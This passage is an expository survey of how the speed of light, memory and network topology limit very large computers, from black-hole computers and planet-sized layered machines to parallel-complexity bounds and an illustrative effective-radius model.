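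Compressing the machine makes it more serial, but only gradually. In Lloyd's formula, memory falls with the three-quarters power of the width if the energy stays the same. Total operations per second don't change, so each remaining bit works faster and the delay ratio falls only with the fourth root of the width. A machine 10,000 times narrower would have a thousandth of the memory and a tenth of the delay ratio.

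The process ends when the kilogram becomes a black hole with a radius of 1.485 × 10^-27 m. It could still perform 5.4258 × 10^50 operations per second, but on only 3.827 × 10^16 bits. A signal would travel around it in about a fifth of the time a bit takes to change, so every bit could influence every other within a single step. The table compares this limit with the one-litre computer and with Lloyd's estimate for a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores one bit per atomic nucleus.

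| One kilogram of matter | Operations per second | Memory in bits | Changes per bit per second | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matter, one litre | 10^40 | 10^25 | 10^15 | 300,000 |
| All mass available as energy, one litre | 5.4 × 10^50 | 2.1 × 10^31 | 2.5 × 10^19 | 10^10 |
| Black hole | 5.4 × 10^50 | 3.8 × 10^16 | 1.4 × 10^34 | 0.2 |

Compressing the machine from one litre to a black hole makes each step faster but does not increase the total number of operations per second. It also cuts memory by a factor of more than 500 trillion. Lloyd advises designers to spread the energy over a large volume for work that divides well or needs much memory, and to concentrate it for work that must proceed one step after another.

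Nobody could build either of the extreme machines with any known technology. The one-litre version would be a plasma at more than half a billion degrees. Even if only one in ten billion operations went wrong, correcting the errors would require it to take in and give off about 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the output of the Sun. Lloyd took this as a reason to run such a machine well below its maximum speed. The black hole would evaporate in about 10^-19 seconds.

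In a later paper, *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025), Reilly and Lloyd called the black hole "the ultimate serial computer" but doubted that anyone could use it. It performs far more operations than it has bits, so it would soon run out of room for the by-products of error correction. At one kilogram, it could tolerate only about one error in 10^15 operations. Its output would emerge as radiation so scrambled that reading the answer might be like breaking a cipher. For AI, they favoured slower hardware, citing the brain as evidence that it can perform better through parallelism and fault tolerance.

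Other physicists dispute Lloyd's speed limit. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* (2005) derives stricter limits from gravity, a thousand times lower than his for parallel computation and a billion times lower for serial computation. By a similar calculation, a one-kilogram black hole could perform about 10^47 operations per second, and the paper concludes that it faces the same limitations as the one-litre computer. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, argued instead that energy alone sets no limit on speed. He described quantum systems that complete a computation of any length while passing through only about three fully distinguishable states, so their speed can grow without limit relative to their energy. He concluded that a speed limit requires further assumptions, such as a maximum density of information and a maximum signal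 speed. Both assumptions concern size directly, because density determines how small a machine with a given memory can be, and signal speed determines how quickly it can consult that memory.

Machines made of ordinary matter face the same tradeoff between capacity and speed. According to Sandberg, molecules start to break apart if they switch more than about 10^15 times per second, so the shortest processing cycle is about a femtosecond. Light travels 300 nanometres in that time. At his estimate of one bit per atom, a diamond sphere 300 nanometres wide would hold about 2.5 billion bits, or 1/40,000 of Cannell's figure for human memory. A sphere large enough to hold that much memory would be 10 micrometres wide, and light would take about 34 cycles to cross it.

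## The case that arrangement matters more than size

Even a microscopic computer can be too large for its parts to stay synchronized if it runs as fast as molecules allow. Most of the parts then have to work without up-to-date information from the others, and the designer has to decide which parts wait for which, and how often. Some writers conclude that these decisions matter more than the machine's size, because only work that involves the whole machine has to wait for signals to cross it.

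### Sandberg's layered machine

In *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg suggested arranging the synchronised groups of an oversized machine in a hierarchy. The groups exchange results at longer intervals to form larger units, which exchange results at still longer intervals. The limit R ≤ tc/2 then applies separately at each level, so larger units have longer cycles.

Signal delay sets a maximum pace for the top level, but the whole can run at any slower pace while its members run fast. Sandberg used this point against the claim, which Cannell also made, that very fast civilisations would lose interest in an outside world that seemed to stand still. Outside events could unfold at a convenient speed for the civilisation as a whole, even if they seemed frozen to each member. For example, a council of fast minds could follow those events by meeting once a day, even if its members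 experienced thousands of years between meetings.

Sandberg modelled this on the brain. In 1999 he asked how people can react quickly when the brain as a whole takes hundreds of milliseconds to act. His answer was that low-level systems do most of the basic processing and often manage perception and behaviour on their own, while slower systems, each made of many low-level ones, step in to regulate them. People tend to believe they consciously started actions that lower levels began several hundred milliseconds before they became aware of them, and they still experience themselves as a single mind. Sandberg conjectured that a hierarchy with more levels could support much larger minds with longer delays. The top level would be very slow but would experience itself as acting in real time.

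The brain is only limited evidence for such a hierarchy. On Sandberg's figures, its slowest level is a few hundred times slower than a single neuron, while the levels of a planet-sized machine could differ in speed by a factor of many millions. A conscious decision that comes 300 milliseconds late can often still correct a movement, but a correction in such a machine may be useless if the lower levels have taken ten million more steps before it arrives.

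### Three layers, from one metre to the width of the Earth

Suppose a machine as wide as the Earth is made of units one metre wide, grouped into regions one kilometre wide. A unit's step is the time light takes to cross it. The last column of the table gives the fastest human-like thought possible at each level if light has to cross that level once every 100-millisecond integration time.

| Layer | Width | Time for light to cross | Steps a unit can take in that time | Maximum pace |
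|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | 1 m | 3.3 nanoseconds | 1 | 30 million times human |
| Region | 1 km | 3.3 microseconds | 1,000 | 30,000 times human |
| Planet | 12,740 km | 42 milliseconds | 12.7 million | 2.4 times human |

A unit can therefore take about 12.7 million steps of its own between planetary exchanges. To a mind running in the unit at the maximum pace, regional exchanges would seem 100 seconds apart and planetary exchanges 15 days apart. Such a system is more like a company than a brain, with employees who speak to their colleagues every couple of minutes and hear from head office twice a month.

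By volume, the planet has room for about 2 × 10^21 units. If every unit had to wait for information from the whole planet before each step, together they would do only as much work as 160 trillion units running freely. Any chain of dependent steps would take 12.7 million times as long as it would inside one unit. The layers recover nearly all of the lost work, provided the units have something useful to do between exchanges, but a unit's information about the far side of the planet is still at least 12.7 million steps old.

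### Steps, long links and hubs

These crossing times assume a direct link between distant parts, but a large machine can't have one for every pair. The number of parts grows with the cube of the radius, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of parts. Sandberg noted that full connection would therefore require links in proportion to the sixth power of the radius, so doubling the radius would multiply the links by 64. Most messages must instead pass through other parts, and the machine's topology, its pattern of connections, determines how many parts each message passes through.

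The cheapest topology links each unit only to its neighbours. A message across the planet would then pass through about 12.7 million units. If each of them held it for one microsecond before sending it on, the holding times would add up to almost 13 seconds, or 300 times as long as light needs for the journey. A few long links could bypass most of these units. In Sandberg's own design for a planet-sized machine, which he called Zeus, each processing node has about 100 links, and about one in a hundred runs to a remote node. (Even this small share of long links would fill most of the interior.)

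Hubs, which are parts with far more links than the rest, also shorten routes. If every part links to one central hub, any two parts are only two steps apart, which is why Bennett's size limit was twice as large for a system with a hub. But the hub has to handle every message, and if it failed, everything else would be disconnected. Two neighbours on the surface would also have to wait for a signal to reach the planet's centre and come back. A hierarchy of hubs spreads the load. If each hub combined a thousand reports into one, eight levels would be enough for all 2 × 10^21 units, although the top hub would receive only information that had already been summarised several times.

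Networks can also acquire hubs without a designer. The lecture slides *small-world networks* (Šubelj, 2025) reproduce the opening of a 1999 paper in which Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert described large networks where a few nodes have very many links and most have few. They argued that this pattern arises because the networks keep growing and new nodes tend to attach to nodes that already have many links. A machine that expanded piece by piece might develop hubs in the same way, whether or not they suited its work.

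### Small-world networks

In 1998, Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz showed how few long links a network needs to keep the paths between its nodes short. They started with a ring of n nodes, each linked to its k nearest neighbours. They then moved the far end of each link, with probability p, to a random node. At p = 0 the network stays a regular ring, and at p = 1 it is completely random.

They measured the resulting network's path length and clustering coefficient. The path length is the number of links on the shortest route between two nodes, averaged over all pairs. The clustering coefficient is the share of possible links among a node's neighbours that exist, averaged over all nodes. In a regular ring of n nodes with k links each, the path length is about n/2k, or 50 steps for 1,000 nodes with 10 links each. In a random network with the same n and k, it is about ln n/ln k, or three steps,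 but there is almost no clustering.

Between these extremes, Watts and Strogatz found a broad range of p in which routes are almost as short as in a random network while clustering stays nearly as high as in the ring. They called such networks small worlds. A single shortcut shortens many routes because it brings the two nodes it joins closer together, along with their neighbours and their neighbours' neighbours. Removing one local link to make the shortcut hardly changes the clustering.

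They then tested three real networks, comparing each with a random network of the same size and average number of links.

| Network | Nodes | Links per node | Path length | Path length if random | Clustering | Clustering if random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film actors who have appeared together | 225,226 | 61 | 3.65 | 2.99 | 0.79 | 0.00027 |
| Power grid of the western United States | 4,941 | 2.67 | 18.7 | 12.4 | 0.080 | 0.005 |
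| Neurons of the worm *C. elegans* | 282 | 14 | 2.65 | 2.25 | 0.28 | 0.05 |

All three networks are small worlds, though routes through the power grid are about 50% longer than in its random counterpart. The combination of tight clusters and short routes suits a layered machine. The clusters can be the units that exchange signals constantly, and the few long links can carry their results elsewhere in a few steps.

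Watts and Strogatz also found in simulations that oscillators with small-world links synchronised almost as readily as oscillators that were all linked to each other, despite having orders of magnitude fewer links. But their networks count every link as one step, however long it is, so the result doesn't show that a planet-sized network could synchronise as easily.

### Finding a short route with local information

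A short route through a network is of little use if the nodes can't find it. In the 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram asked people in Nebraska to get a letter to a stranger in Massachusetts by passing it only to someone they knew on a first-name basis. The letters that arrived passed through an average of between five and six intermediaries, although nobody had a map of the whole network. Kleinberg (1999), in *The Small-World Phenomenon*, asked what kind of network lets people find such short routes without a map.

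His model is an n-by-n grid of nodes. Each node has links to its near neighbours and a few long links. The probability of a long link between two nodes is proportional to d^-r, where d is their distance on the grid and r is a number the modeller chooses. The node holding a message has information about the grid, the target's position and its own links, but not about the long links of nodes the message has yet to visit.

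At r = 0, long links go to any node with equal probability, much as in the Watts–Strogatz model. Short routes exist, but Kleinberg proved that no method restricted to local information can find them reliably. The average number of steps such a method takes is at least proportional to n^(2/3). This is because the region within n^(2/3) steps of the target contains roughly n^(4/3) of the n² nodes, so a random long link lands there with probability about n^(-2/3), and a message passes through about n^(2/3) nodes before reaching one with such a link. If the message enters the region without using such a link, it still takes about n^(2/3) steps to walk to the target.

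At r = 2, if each node passes the message to whichever of its contacts is closest to the target, the average number of steps is at most proportional to (log n)². Doubling the distance cuts the chance of a link to any given node to a quarter, but there are about four times as many nodes at that range, so long links are spread evenly over all scales of distance. Wherever the message is, it takes about log n steps to find a link that halves the remaining distance, and about log n halvings to reach the target. For a grid with a million nodes on a side, ignoring constant factors, (log n)² is about 400, while n^(2/3) is 10,000.

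No other value of r does as well. Below 2, the long links help too little once a message is near the target. Above 2, most of them are too short, so a message travels a long way before it reaches a node with a link that helps much. In a grid with more dimensions, the best r equals the number of dimensions. A solid planet-sized machine would therefore need long links whose probability falls with the cube of the distance.

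Even in the best arrangement, a search that uses only local information visits more nodes than the shortest route contains. Giakkoupis and Schabanel note in *Optimal Path Search in Small Worlds* that the shortest routes in Kleinberg's network have a length proportional to log n, where n is the number of nodes, while the best local method visits a number of nodes proportional to (log n)². A machine could avoid the extra visits by storing a complete map of its links. But every node, or at least every hub, would need a copy, and a report of a broken link would take up to 42 milliseconds to cross the planet.

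In *Greedy Routing and the Algorithmic Small-World Phenomenon*, Bringmann, Keusch and colleagues (2016) argued that Kleinberg's model has severe shortcomings that limit its use for real networks. They studied a more flexible class of random networks, in which each node needs to know only about its direct neighbours. A local backtracking rule ensured that messages arrived, without making the number of steps grow faster than necessary.

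The builders of a machine can choose its links. The review *The structure and function of complex networks* concludes from Kleinberg's work that many networks don't allow fast local search, but that engineers can design networks that do. They may not need a complete plan. *How Do Networks Become Navigable?* describes a process of gradual rewiring that produces networks whose delivery times match or beat Kleinberg's optimum.

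### Why fewer steps may not mean less delay

No topology shortens the physical distance between two parts, and a route with few steps can be longer than one with many. For example, in Sandberg's Zeus, a sphere 18,000 km wide, a random network with 100 links per node would have a path length of about 14 steps. This assumes about 5 × 10^28 nodes, the number that would fit by his dimensions. He gave the number as 5 × 10^37, which is more than a solid sphere of that size could hold.

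Sandberg took the average long link to be about 12,000 km, which light covers in 40 milliseconds. A route of only 14 such links would take 560 milliseconds. That is nine times as long as light needs to cross the whole machine in a straight line, because the message would spend most of its time going back and forth across the planet.

The best topology therefore depends on how long each node holds a message. If the delay is a microsecond, going through millions of neighbours is far slower than taking a few long detours. If it is a picosecond, the shortest physical route is better, even with many steps. Kleinberg's rule is a compromise, since each step has to bring the message closer to its target. With any topology, a message needs at least 42 milliseconds to cross the diameter of an Earth-sized machine and 60 to cross that of Zeus.

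### The Dyson Minds workshop

In June 2025, about 25 researchers in astronomy, engineering, AI, philosophy and other fields discussed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology how a mind would work if its minimum delay were measured in years. *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (Curtis, Adams and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. A Dyson Mind is a hypothetical intelligence made of a swarm of machines that collect energy around a star or, in the workshop's main case, around the very massive black hole at the centre of a galaxy. The researchers wanted to work out what astronomers should look for, but the answer depends on how such a mind would be organised.

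A wider swarm can intercept more energy, but its parts are farther apart. Signal delays would be about ten minutes around a star like the Sun and from days to several years around a massive black hole. Curtis and colleagues write that whether the swarm is a single intelligence or a looser federation may depend more on latency than on total power. In their example, a swarm with a radius of one parsec orbits a black hole of ten million solar masses. A signal from the centre takes 3.3 years to reach the edge, during which a one-metre unit could take 3 × 10^16 steps.

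At this scale, short, urgent messages would go by light and bulk data on physical storage devices. A radio link of a few gigabits per second would need about a day to send a 10-terabyte disk, so the participants considered couriers, storage devices that travel along orbits from one part of the swarm to another. One orbit at a distance of a parsec takes about 30,000 years, but a courier carrying a zettabyte (10^21 bytes) would deliver about as much data as the radio link could send in that time.

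The workshop recommended that the swarm's computing "map locally, reduce rarely", meaning that each node does as much as it can with its neighbours and the whole swarm combines results only when necessary. Evolutionary algorithms, which try many candidate solutions and recombine the best, fit this pattern because the trials are independent. Nodes could exchange solutions when their orbits brought them close together, and the failure of one node would do little harm.

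Such a mind would have several "rates of cognition". It would have fast controllers near the energy collectors, a handful of coordinators for each ring of the swarm, and a global synchroniser if it needed to be coherent. The slower layers would gradually shape the goals and incentives of the faster ones. This improves on the analogy with the brain, where slow levels step in to correct fast ones, because a correction has to arrive in time, while a goal can still guide a fast layer long after it arrives.

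The workshop classified Dyson Minds in two ways. The first is whether a mind is coherent, meaning it stays bound together as one entity, or incoherent, meaning it is more like an ecosystem whose members sometimes cooperate, sometimes compete, and may share only minimal rules for communicating. The second is whether a civilisation engineered the mind deliberately or it emerged from interactions among autonomous machines. The two distinctions are independent, so an engineered mind could be incoherent. A coherent mind could also set aside part of itself to run as an ecosystem.

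Curtis and colleagues suggest that a coherent mind may have no maximum size, as long as its architecture can adapt to ever longer delays. That is a much stronger claim than Sandberg's, and it depends on what counts as one mind. They expect that a Dyson Mind would probably never be tightly synchronised, so something else would have to keep it coherent, such as a common purpose. They note that building a large swarm would require continuity of purpose over tens of thousands of years, and it is uncertain whether distant parts would keep the same goals for that long. The workshop produced expert judgement and some calculations, but it didn't test the claims. Participants proposed a simulator that would model designs of different sizes, including their delays, power and cooling.

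Better connections could even harm an incoherent mind. Watts and Strogatz simulated players of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying a partner although both do better if they cooperate. The players used a version of tit for tat, repaying cooperation and betrayal in kind. Cooperation was less likely to emerge in networks with more shortcuts. This is one simple game, but it suggests that a topology that moves data efficiently may not be the best one for keeping independent agents cooperative.

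### Tasks that need frequent global exchanges

The main objection to layers follows from Cannell's premise that general intelligence needs dense connections over long distances. If he is right, the units have little to do on their own between planetary exchanges. Suppose a task has a million steps, each of which needs results from every part of the machine working on it. Signal delay alone would take nearly 12 hours in a planet-sized machine, 3.3 seconds in a region one kilometre wide, and 3.3 milliseconds in a single one-metre unit. Faster units and better topology can't shorten the planetary delay, because it is set by distance and the speed of light.

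Defenders of the layered machine can reply that the planet should send such a task to a compact core instead of doing it as a whole. Curtis and colleagues describe a version in which a Dyson Mind does highly serial work at a few concentrated nodes, while the rest of the swarm beams energy to them and aggressive cooling carries their heat to radiators. They expect these nodes to be less efficient than the rest of the swarm, so a designer would use them only where speed is worth the extra energy.

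In an Earth-sized machine with its core at the centre, data from the surface would reach the core in 21 milliseconds, and the answer would take as long to return. The computation would take 3.3 milliseconds, so the whole task would take about 46 milliseconds instead of 12 hours.

This works only if the core can hold everything the task requires. A one-metre core has about one part in 2 × 10^21 of the planet's volume. If each step depends on data from elsewhere on the planet, and the core can't predict which data it will need, every request to the surface takes another 42 milliseconds, and the million steps again take nearly 12 hours. A larger core would hold more data but run more slowly.

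For tasks that do fit, the planet performs no better than a small fast machine of the same design as its core, and may do slightly worse. If the small machine already had the data, it would finish 42 milliseconds earlier, a lead of 15 days at the core's maximum pace.

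## How far work can be divided before waiting cancels the gain

A planet-sized machine can run a serial task on a compact core, so it gains from its size only on work it can divide among distant parts. Supporters of large and small machines disagree mainly about how much thinking can be divided this way. Computer scientists have studied the limits of parallel work since the 1960s. Most of their results ignore distance, so it is easiest to leave it out at first.

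### Serial depth

The serial depth of a task is the number of steps a machine must take one after another, however many processors it has. To add up a thousand numbers, one processor makes 999 additions in a row. Five hundred processors can add the numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on until they finish in ten rounds. This still takes 999 additions in total, but only ten steps have to happen in sequence, so the task's serial depth is ten.

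If each clue in a treasure hunt gives the location of the next, a thousand searchers are no faster than one, because they have to read the clues in order. They can avoid this only if there are enough of them to dig everywhere at once. Depth, the number of steps that must happen in sequence, therefore depends on the method as well as the task, and a machine can sometimes reduce it by using a method that takes much more total work.

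### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

In 1967, the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out how strongly a small amount of serial work limits a parallel machine. Suppose a fraction t of a job's running time on one processor is serial, and the rest divides perfectly among N processors. In the form given by Karp, Jansson and colleagues (2024), in *Supercomputers as a Continuous Medium*, the job then runs faster by a factor of

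1/(t + (1 − t)/N).

If a job takes one processor 100 hours and one of those hours is serial, the serial fraction t is 0.01. A thousand processors finish in an hour and six minutes, which is 91 times faster. A million processors need an hour and a third of a second. No number of processors can make the job more than 100 times faster.

John Gustafson replied in 1988 that people who get a bigger computer usually give it a bigger problem. If the serial part stays at one hour and the parallel part grows to fill a 100-hour run, a thousand processors do 99,000 hours of parallel work in the remaining 99 hours. One processor would need 99,001 hours for the same job, so the speed-up is about 990. Gustafson's formula is N + (1 − N)t, where t is now the serial fraction of the parallel machine's running time.

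The two laws give the same speedup for any particular job. In Gustafson's example, the serial hour is about a thousandth of one percent of the total work, so Amdahl's formula also gives a speedup of 990. Amdahl's law fits a race to answer one fixed question, where a fast processor is worth more than many slow ones. If the contest is over how much a machine can find out in a year, and the machine can choose larger questions as it grows, Gustafson's law is the better guide and size counts for much more.

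### Brent's bound

A single serial fraction is a crude description of most tasks, which have room for many processors at some stages and few at others. A bound named after the computer scientist Richard Brent needs only the total work W, counted in operations, and the serial depth D. Sort the operations into D levels, so that each level depends only on the ones before it. With p processors, a level of w operations takes w/p steps, rounded up, which is at most (w − 1)/p + 1. Adding up the levels gives a running time of at most

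D + (W − D)/p steps.

The time also can't be less than D or W/p. A task with a million operations and a depth of 1,000 therefore takes 1,000 processors between 1,000 and 1,999 steps. More processors could at best halve that time, because the depth alone takes 1,000 steps.

The ratio W/D gives the number of processors a task can use well. An Earth-sized machine has room for about 10^21 units of one cubic metre each. To keep them all busy, a single task would need at least that many operations for each step of its depth. Few tasks have that many, but the machine could use the idle units by working on many tasks at once.

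### Problems that may not divide

Some problems seem to have a large depth whatever the method. Complexity theorists make this precise with two classes, defined by how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with its size n. The class P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. The class NC contains those that a parallel computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of log n, using a number of processors that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. When n is a billion, (log₂ n)² is only about 900.

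Every problem in NC is also in P, but most researchers believe the reverse is false, though nobody has proved it. In *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, Markov (2014) describes this belief as a conjecture meant to explain why many problems with efficient solutions have not parallelised efficiently.

A P-complete problem is one of the hardest in P to parallelise. A fast parallel procedure can translate any other problem in P into it, so a fast parallel solution to one P-complete problem would give a fast parallel solution to every problem in P. The standard example is finding the output of a given circuit of logic gates. A circuit can represent any calculation of limited length, so a fast parallel method that worked for all circuits would work for every such calculation.

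A P-complete problem may still allow some parallel speed-up. *Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete* proves the property for a simple model of a fluid, in which particles move and collide on a grid, but notes that a smaller speed-up might still be possible. If predicting t steps of the fluid took only √t parallel steps, a forecast a million steps ahead would take a thousand. Even this is unlikely for some problems. The paper cites Condon's result that evaluating a square circuit, which is as wide as it is deep, takes a number of parallel steps proportional to its depth, unless every problem in P allows a speed-up of this kind.

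More processors help even when a circuit is as deep as it is wide. One processor needs 10^12 steps to evaluate a circuit a million gates wide and a million deep, while a million processors need only a million steps.

A deep task also doesn't necessarily involve long waits for light. In the lattice gas, the next state of each grid point depends only on the points around it. An Earth-sized machine could therefore simulate an Earth-sized grid for any number of steps, with each unit exchanging data only with its neighbours. Distance becomes a problem when a task is deep and each step depends on results from far away.

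### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) argues that for many important problems in machine learning, more parallel computation isn't enough and progress requires more serial steps. The paper uses Sudoku as an example. A solver can fill in many blanks of an easy puzzle independently, but in a hard puzzle each blank depends on others, so the solver needs a long chain of reasoning. A large set of easy puzzles may take as much total work as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the easy set.

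They call a problem inherently serial if no circuit of polynomial width and polylogarithmic depth can solve it, which is equivalent to saying that it lies outside NC. Their hypothesis names four kinds of inherently serial problem:

- predicting cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change state according to their neighbours
- predicting the motion of many interacting bodies
- making sequences of decisions
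- answering mathematical questions.

Physicists have shown that billiard balls bouncing off each other and off walls can carry out any computation. A program that could always find the balls' final positions without working through the collisions in order could therefore skip ahead in any computation, which most researchers think impossible. Liu and colleagues prove that choosing well in some decision problems requires serial computation.

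Liu and colleagues also apply the distinction to AI models. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, has a fixed number of layers, so the depth of a single pass is the same however hard the question is. It gets around this limit through chain-of-thought reasoning, which means writing out intermediate steps and reading them back. Each written step adds another pass and so increases the serial depth. The researchers prove that a diffusion model, which generates an image or text by refining noise over many rounds, can't solve inherently serial problems if the network inside it has constant depth, even with infinitely many rounds.

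These results support the claim that speed matters for reasoning, and Liu and colleagues recommend investing in faster processors with lower latency. But the results don't show that most thinking is serial. The hypothesis depends on the unproved conjecture about P, and it concerns the hardest cases of each problem. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel method may handle most cases in practice, or give an approximate answer that is good enough. For problems outside P, such as many kinds of exhaustive search, they expect the amount of computation to matter more than whether the steps run in sequence.

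The hypothesis also says nothing about distance, and a planet-sized machine could work through a long proof in its compact core.

### The effective radius

A simple model shows what distance adds. It is an illustration, not a published result. Take a spherical machine of radius R that performs ρ operations per second in each cubic metre. A task requires W operations and g global exchanges, and everything stops during an exchange until light has crossed the machine. The total time is the time spent working plus the time spent waiting:

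T = 3W/(4πρR³) + 2gR/c.

A larger radius shortens the work and lengthens the waits. The total is smallest where a slight increase in R saves exactly as much work as it adds in waiting, which means that 9W/(4πρR⁴) = 2g/c. Rearranging gives the effective radius for the task:

R⁴ = 9Wc/(8πgρ).

Suppose W is 10^24 operations, which would take Frontier, an American supercomputer that performs about 1.1 × 10^18 operations per second, ten and a half days. Let ρ be 10^17, roughly what three square metres of Nvidia's A100 chips can do on the figures Karp and colleagues use. If the task needs a million global exchanges, its effective radius is about 181 m. A machine of that size works for 0.4 seconds and waits for 1.2. In this model, a machine of the best size always waits three times as long as it works, whatever numbers are chosen, so idle processors don't prove that a machine is too large.

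The table compares that machine with a room-sized and an Earth-sized one of the same density, doing the same amount of work.

| Global exchanges | Effective radius | Time at that radius | Room-sized machine (radius 15 m) | Earth-sized machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 km | 51 microseconds | 12 minutes | 42 milliseconds |
| 100 | 1.8 km | 1.6 milliseconds | 12 minutes | 4 seconds |
| 10,000 | 570 m | 51 milliseconds | 12 minutes | 7 minutes |
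| 1 million | 181 m | 1.6 seconds | 12 minutes | 12 hours |
| 100 million | 57 m | 51 seconds | 12 minutes | 49 days |
| 10 billion | 18 m | 27 minutes | 28 minutes | 13 years |

The room-sized machine beats the planet-sized one on this task once the task needs more than about 17,000 exchanges. In most rows of the table, though, a machine between the size of a large building and a small town does much better than either.

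The effective radius changes slowly because it depends on the fourth root of the other quantities. Cutting the number of exchanges ten-thousandfold, from a million to 100, makes the best machine only ten times wider, but the task finishes in a thousandth of the time. A designer who wants a faster answer can therefore gain more from a method with fewer exchanges than from a larger machine. The best radius also grows only tenfold when a task needs 10,000 times as many operations.

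The model assumes that capacity grows with volume. It may grow only with surface area, because a machine has to get rid of its heat through its surface. If each square metre of surface supports κ operations per second, the total time is W/(4πκR²) + 2gR/c, and the effective radius is given by

R³ = Wc/(4πgκ).

For a machine with the same capacity as the first one had at a radius of 181 m, the best radius is now 158 m. The best radius also depends more strongly on the number of exchanges than before. Reducing the exchanges from a million to 100 makes it about 22 times as large, or 3.4 km.

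### When an Earth-sized machine loses to a compact one

A planet probably wouldn't be packed with chips as densely as a room, so a more modest comparison gives the Earth-sized machine 1,000 times the capacity of the compact one. Suppose a task takes the compact machine an hour, with negligible waiting. If the work divides perfectly, the larger machine does it in 3.6 seconds, which leaves 3,596 seconds for global exchanges of 42.5 milliseconds each. The larger machine therefore finishes first only if the task needs fewer than about 85,000 exchanges.

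Extra capacity hardly changes this threshold. With unlimited processors, the larger machine would save at most another 3.6 seconds, enough time for about 85 more exchanges. The threshold rises in proportion to the length of the task, so it is more useful as a rate. The Earth-sized machine is slower if the task needs more than about 23 global exchanges for every second the compact machine would take.

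If the compact machine runs a mind at a million times human speed, it does 114 years of thinking in an hour, and the threshold is one exchange per half day of that thinking. The next table shows how long the Earth-sized machine would take to do the same thinking if it required global exchanges at different intervals. The intervals are measured in the fast mind's subjective time.

| One global exchange per | Number of exchanges | Time for the Earth-sized machine |
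|---|---|---|
| 100 milliseconds, one integration time | 36 billion | 48 years |
| Hour | 1 million | 12 hours |
| Day | 42,000 | 30 minutes |
| Week | 6,000 | 4 minutes |
| Year | 114 | 8 seconds |

The large machine is too slow to compete if each of its thoughts needs memories from all over the planet. But if its regions can work alone for a week and then compare results, as many human researchers do, it finishes 14 times sooner than the compact one. This comparison assumes that the 114 years of thought can be divided into a thousand equal streams, which the Serial Scaling Hypothesis gives reason to doubt for some tasks. The model therefore shows what the outcome depends on, but not which machine would win.

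### Published limits from the speed of light

Fisher (1988), in *Your favorite parallel algorithms might not be as fast as you think*, derived a related limit without assuming any particular number of exchanges. He proved that on a d-dimensional machine with a finite signal speed, a problem with I inputs, K outputs and T operations takes a time at least proportional to the largest of I^(1/d), K^(1/d) and T^(1/(d+1)).

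The last of these has a simple explanation. An operation can affect the answer only if a signal from it reaches the place where the answer appears in time. In a time t, signals can arrive from a region whose radius is proportional to t and whose volume is proportional to t³. The processors in that region can work for at most a time t, so the number of operations they contribute grows at most as t⁴. The time a solid machine needs therefore grows at least as the fourth root of the number of operations, so sixteen times as much work takes at least twice as long.

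If the number of exchanges stays fixed, the time at the effective radius follows the same fourth-root rule. In the example with 10^24 operations, Fisher's reasoning with the same density gives a minimum of about 24 microseconds for an answer at the machine's centre. The model's best time with a single exchange is 51 microseconds, which is close to the physical limit, so the same holds for tasks with almost no global exchanges. With a million exchanges the best time is 1.6 seconds, and nearly all of the extra time comes from consulting the whole machine repeatedly.

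Markov considers Fisher's bound reasonably tight, unlike most physical limits on computing, which are too loose to affect real machines. He also uses it to argue, against Gustafson, that a machine with N times as many processors can't always do N times as much work in the same time, because the extra processors are farther away. He makes an exception for web search and the processing of images and sound, where distant parts seldom need each other's results.

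Vitanyi (1987), in *Locality, Communication, and Interconnect Length in Multicomputers*, reached a related conclusion from geometry alone. Processors take up space, so N of them fill a sphere with a radius proportional to N^(1/3), and any computation that uses them all takes time at least proportional to that radius. No physical machine can therefore achieve the running times that define NC once problems become large enough. For example, in a method with n² processors and (log n)² steps, signals have to cross a distance proportional to n^(2/3), which grows much faster than the number of steps.

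How large n must be for the bound to matter depends on the hardware. For a billion inputs, that method uses 10^18 processors and about 900 steps. If each processor has a volume of one cubic millimetre, the machine is 1.2 km wide. Light takes 4 microseconds to cross it, or about 4,000 steps of a nanosecond each, which is longer than the whole calculation was supposed to take. With processors a thousand times narrower, the machine is 1.2 m wide and a crossing takes only four steps. Vitanyi was impatient with colleagues who dismissed his bound because it matters only for large n, since the theory they relied on also holds only for large n.

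Vitanyi showed that networks with few steps between processors also have this problem. In a hypercube, each of 2^n processors has links to n others, and a message needs at most n steps. He proved that the average link in such a network must be long, even if wires take up no space. A hypercube of 10^21 processors of one cubic metre each, about enough to fill the Earth, would need links averaging at least 40 km.

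In *Horizons of Parallel Computation*, Bilardi and Preparata (1993) concluded that if engineers reached the physical limits on signal speed and device size, the machines that remained scalable would be meshes of synchronised modules of limited size, each linked only to its neighbours. Such a mesh resembles the lowest layers of Sandberg's hierarchy more than a single planetary mind.

Formal work on spatial limits has remained a small part of complexity theory. *Spatial Machines* (Feldman and Shapiro, 1992) presented a model it described as a more realistic approach to parallel computation, but *Realizable Circuit Complexity* (2025) still finds surprisingly little such work and traces nearly all of it to Fisher's three-page note.

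Karp and colleagues published the closest counterpart to the effective-radius model. They treat a supercomputer as a continuous material with a given computing power, memory and bandwidth per unit of volume. They add up the times for moving data, computing and sending signals across the machine, then find the volume that minimizes the total. As in the simpler effective-radius model, using only part of a machine is sometimes faster than using all of it.

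They tested three standard calculations. Signal delay soon became the main limit for the conjugate gradient method, which solves large systems of equations by repeatedly improving a guess and has to combine numbers from the whole machine in every round. The same happened with the Fourier transform, where every output depends on every input. Matrix multiplication did better because each output depends on only a small part of the data.

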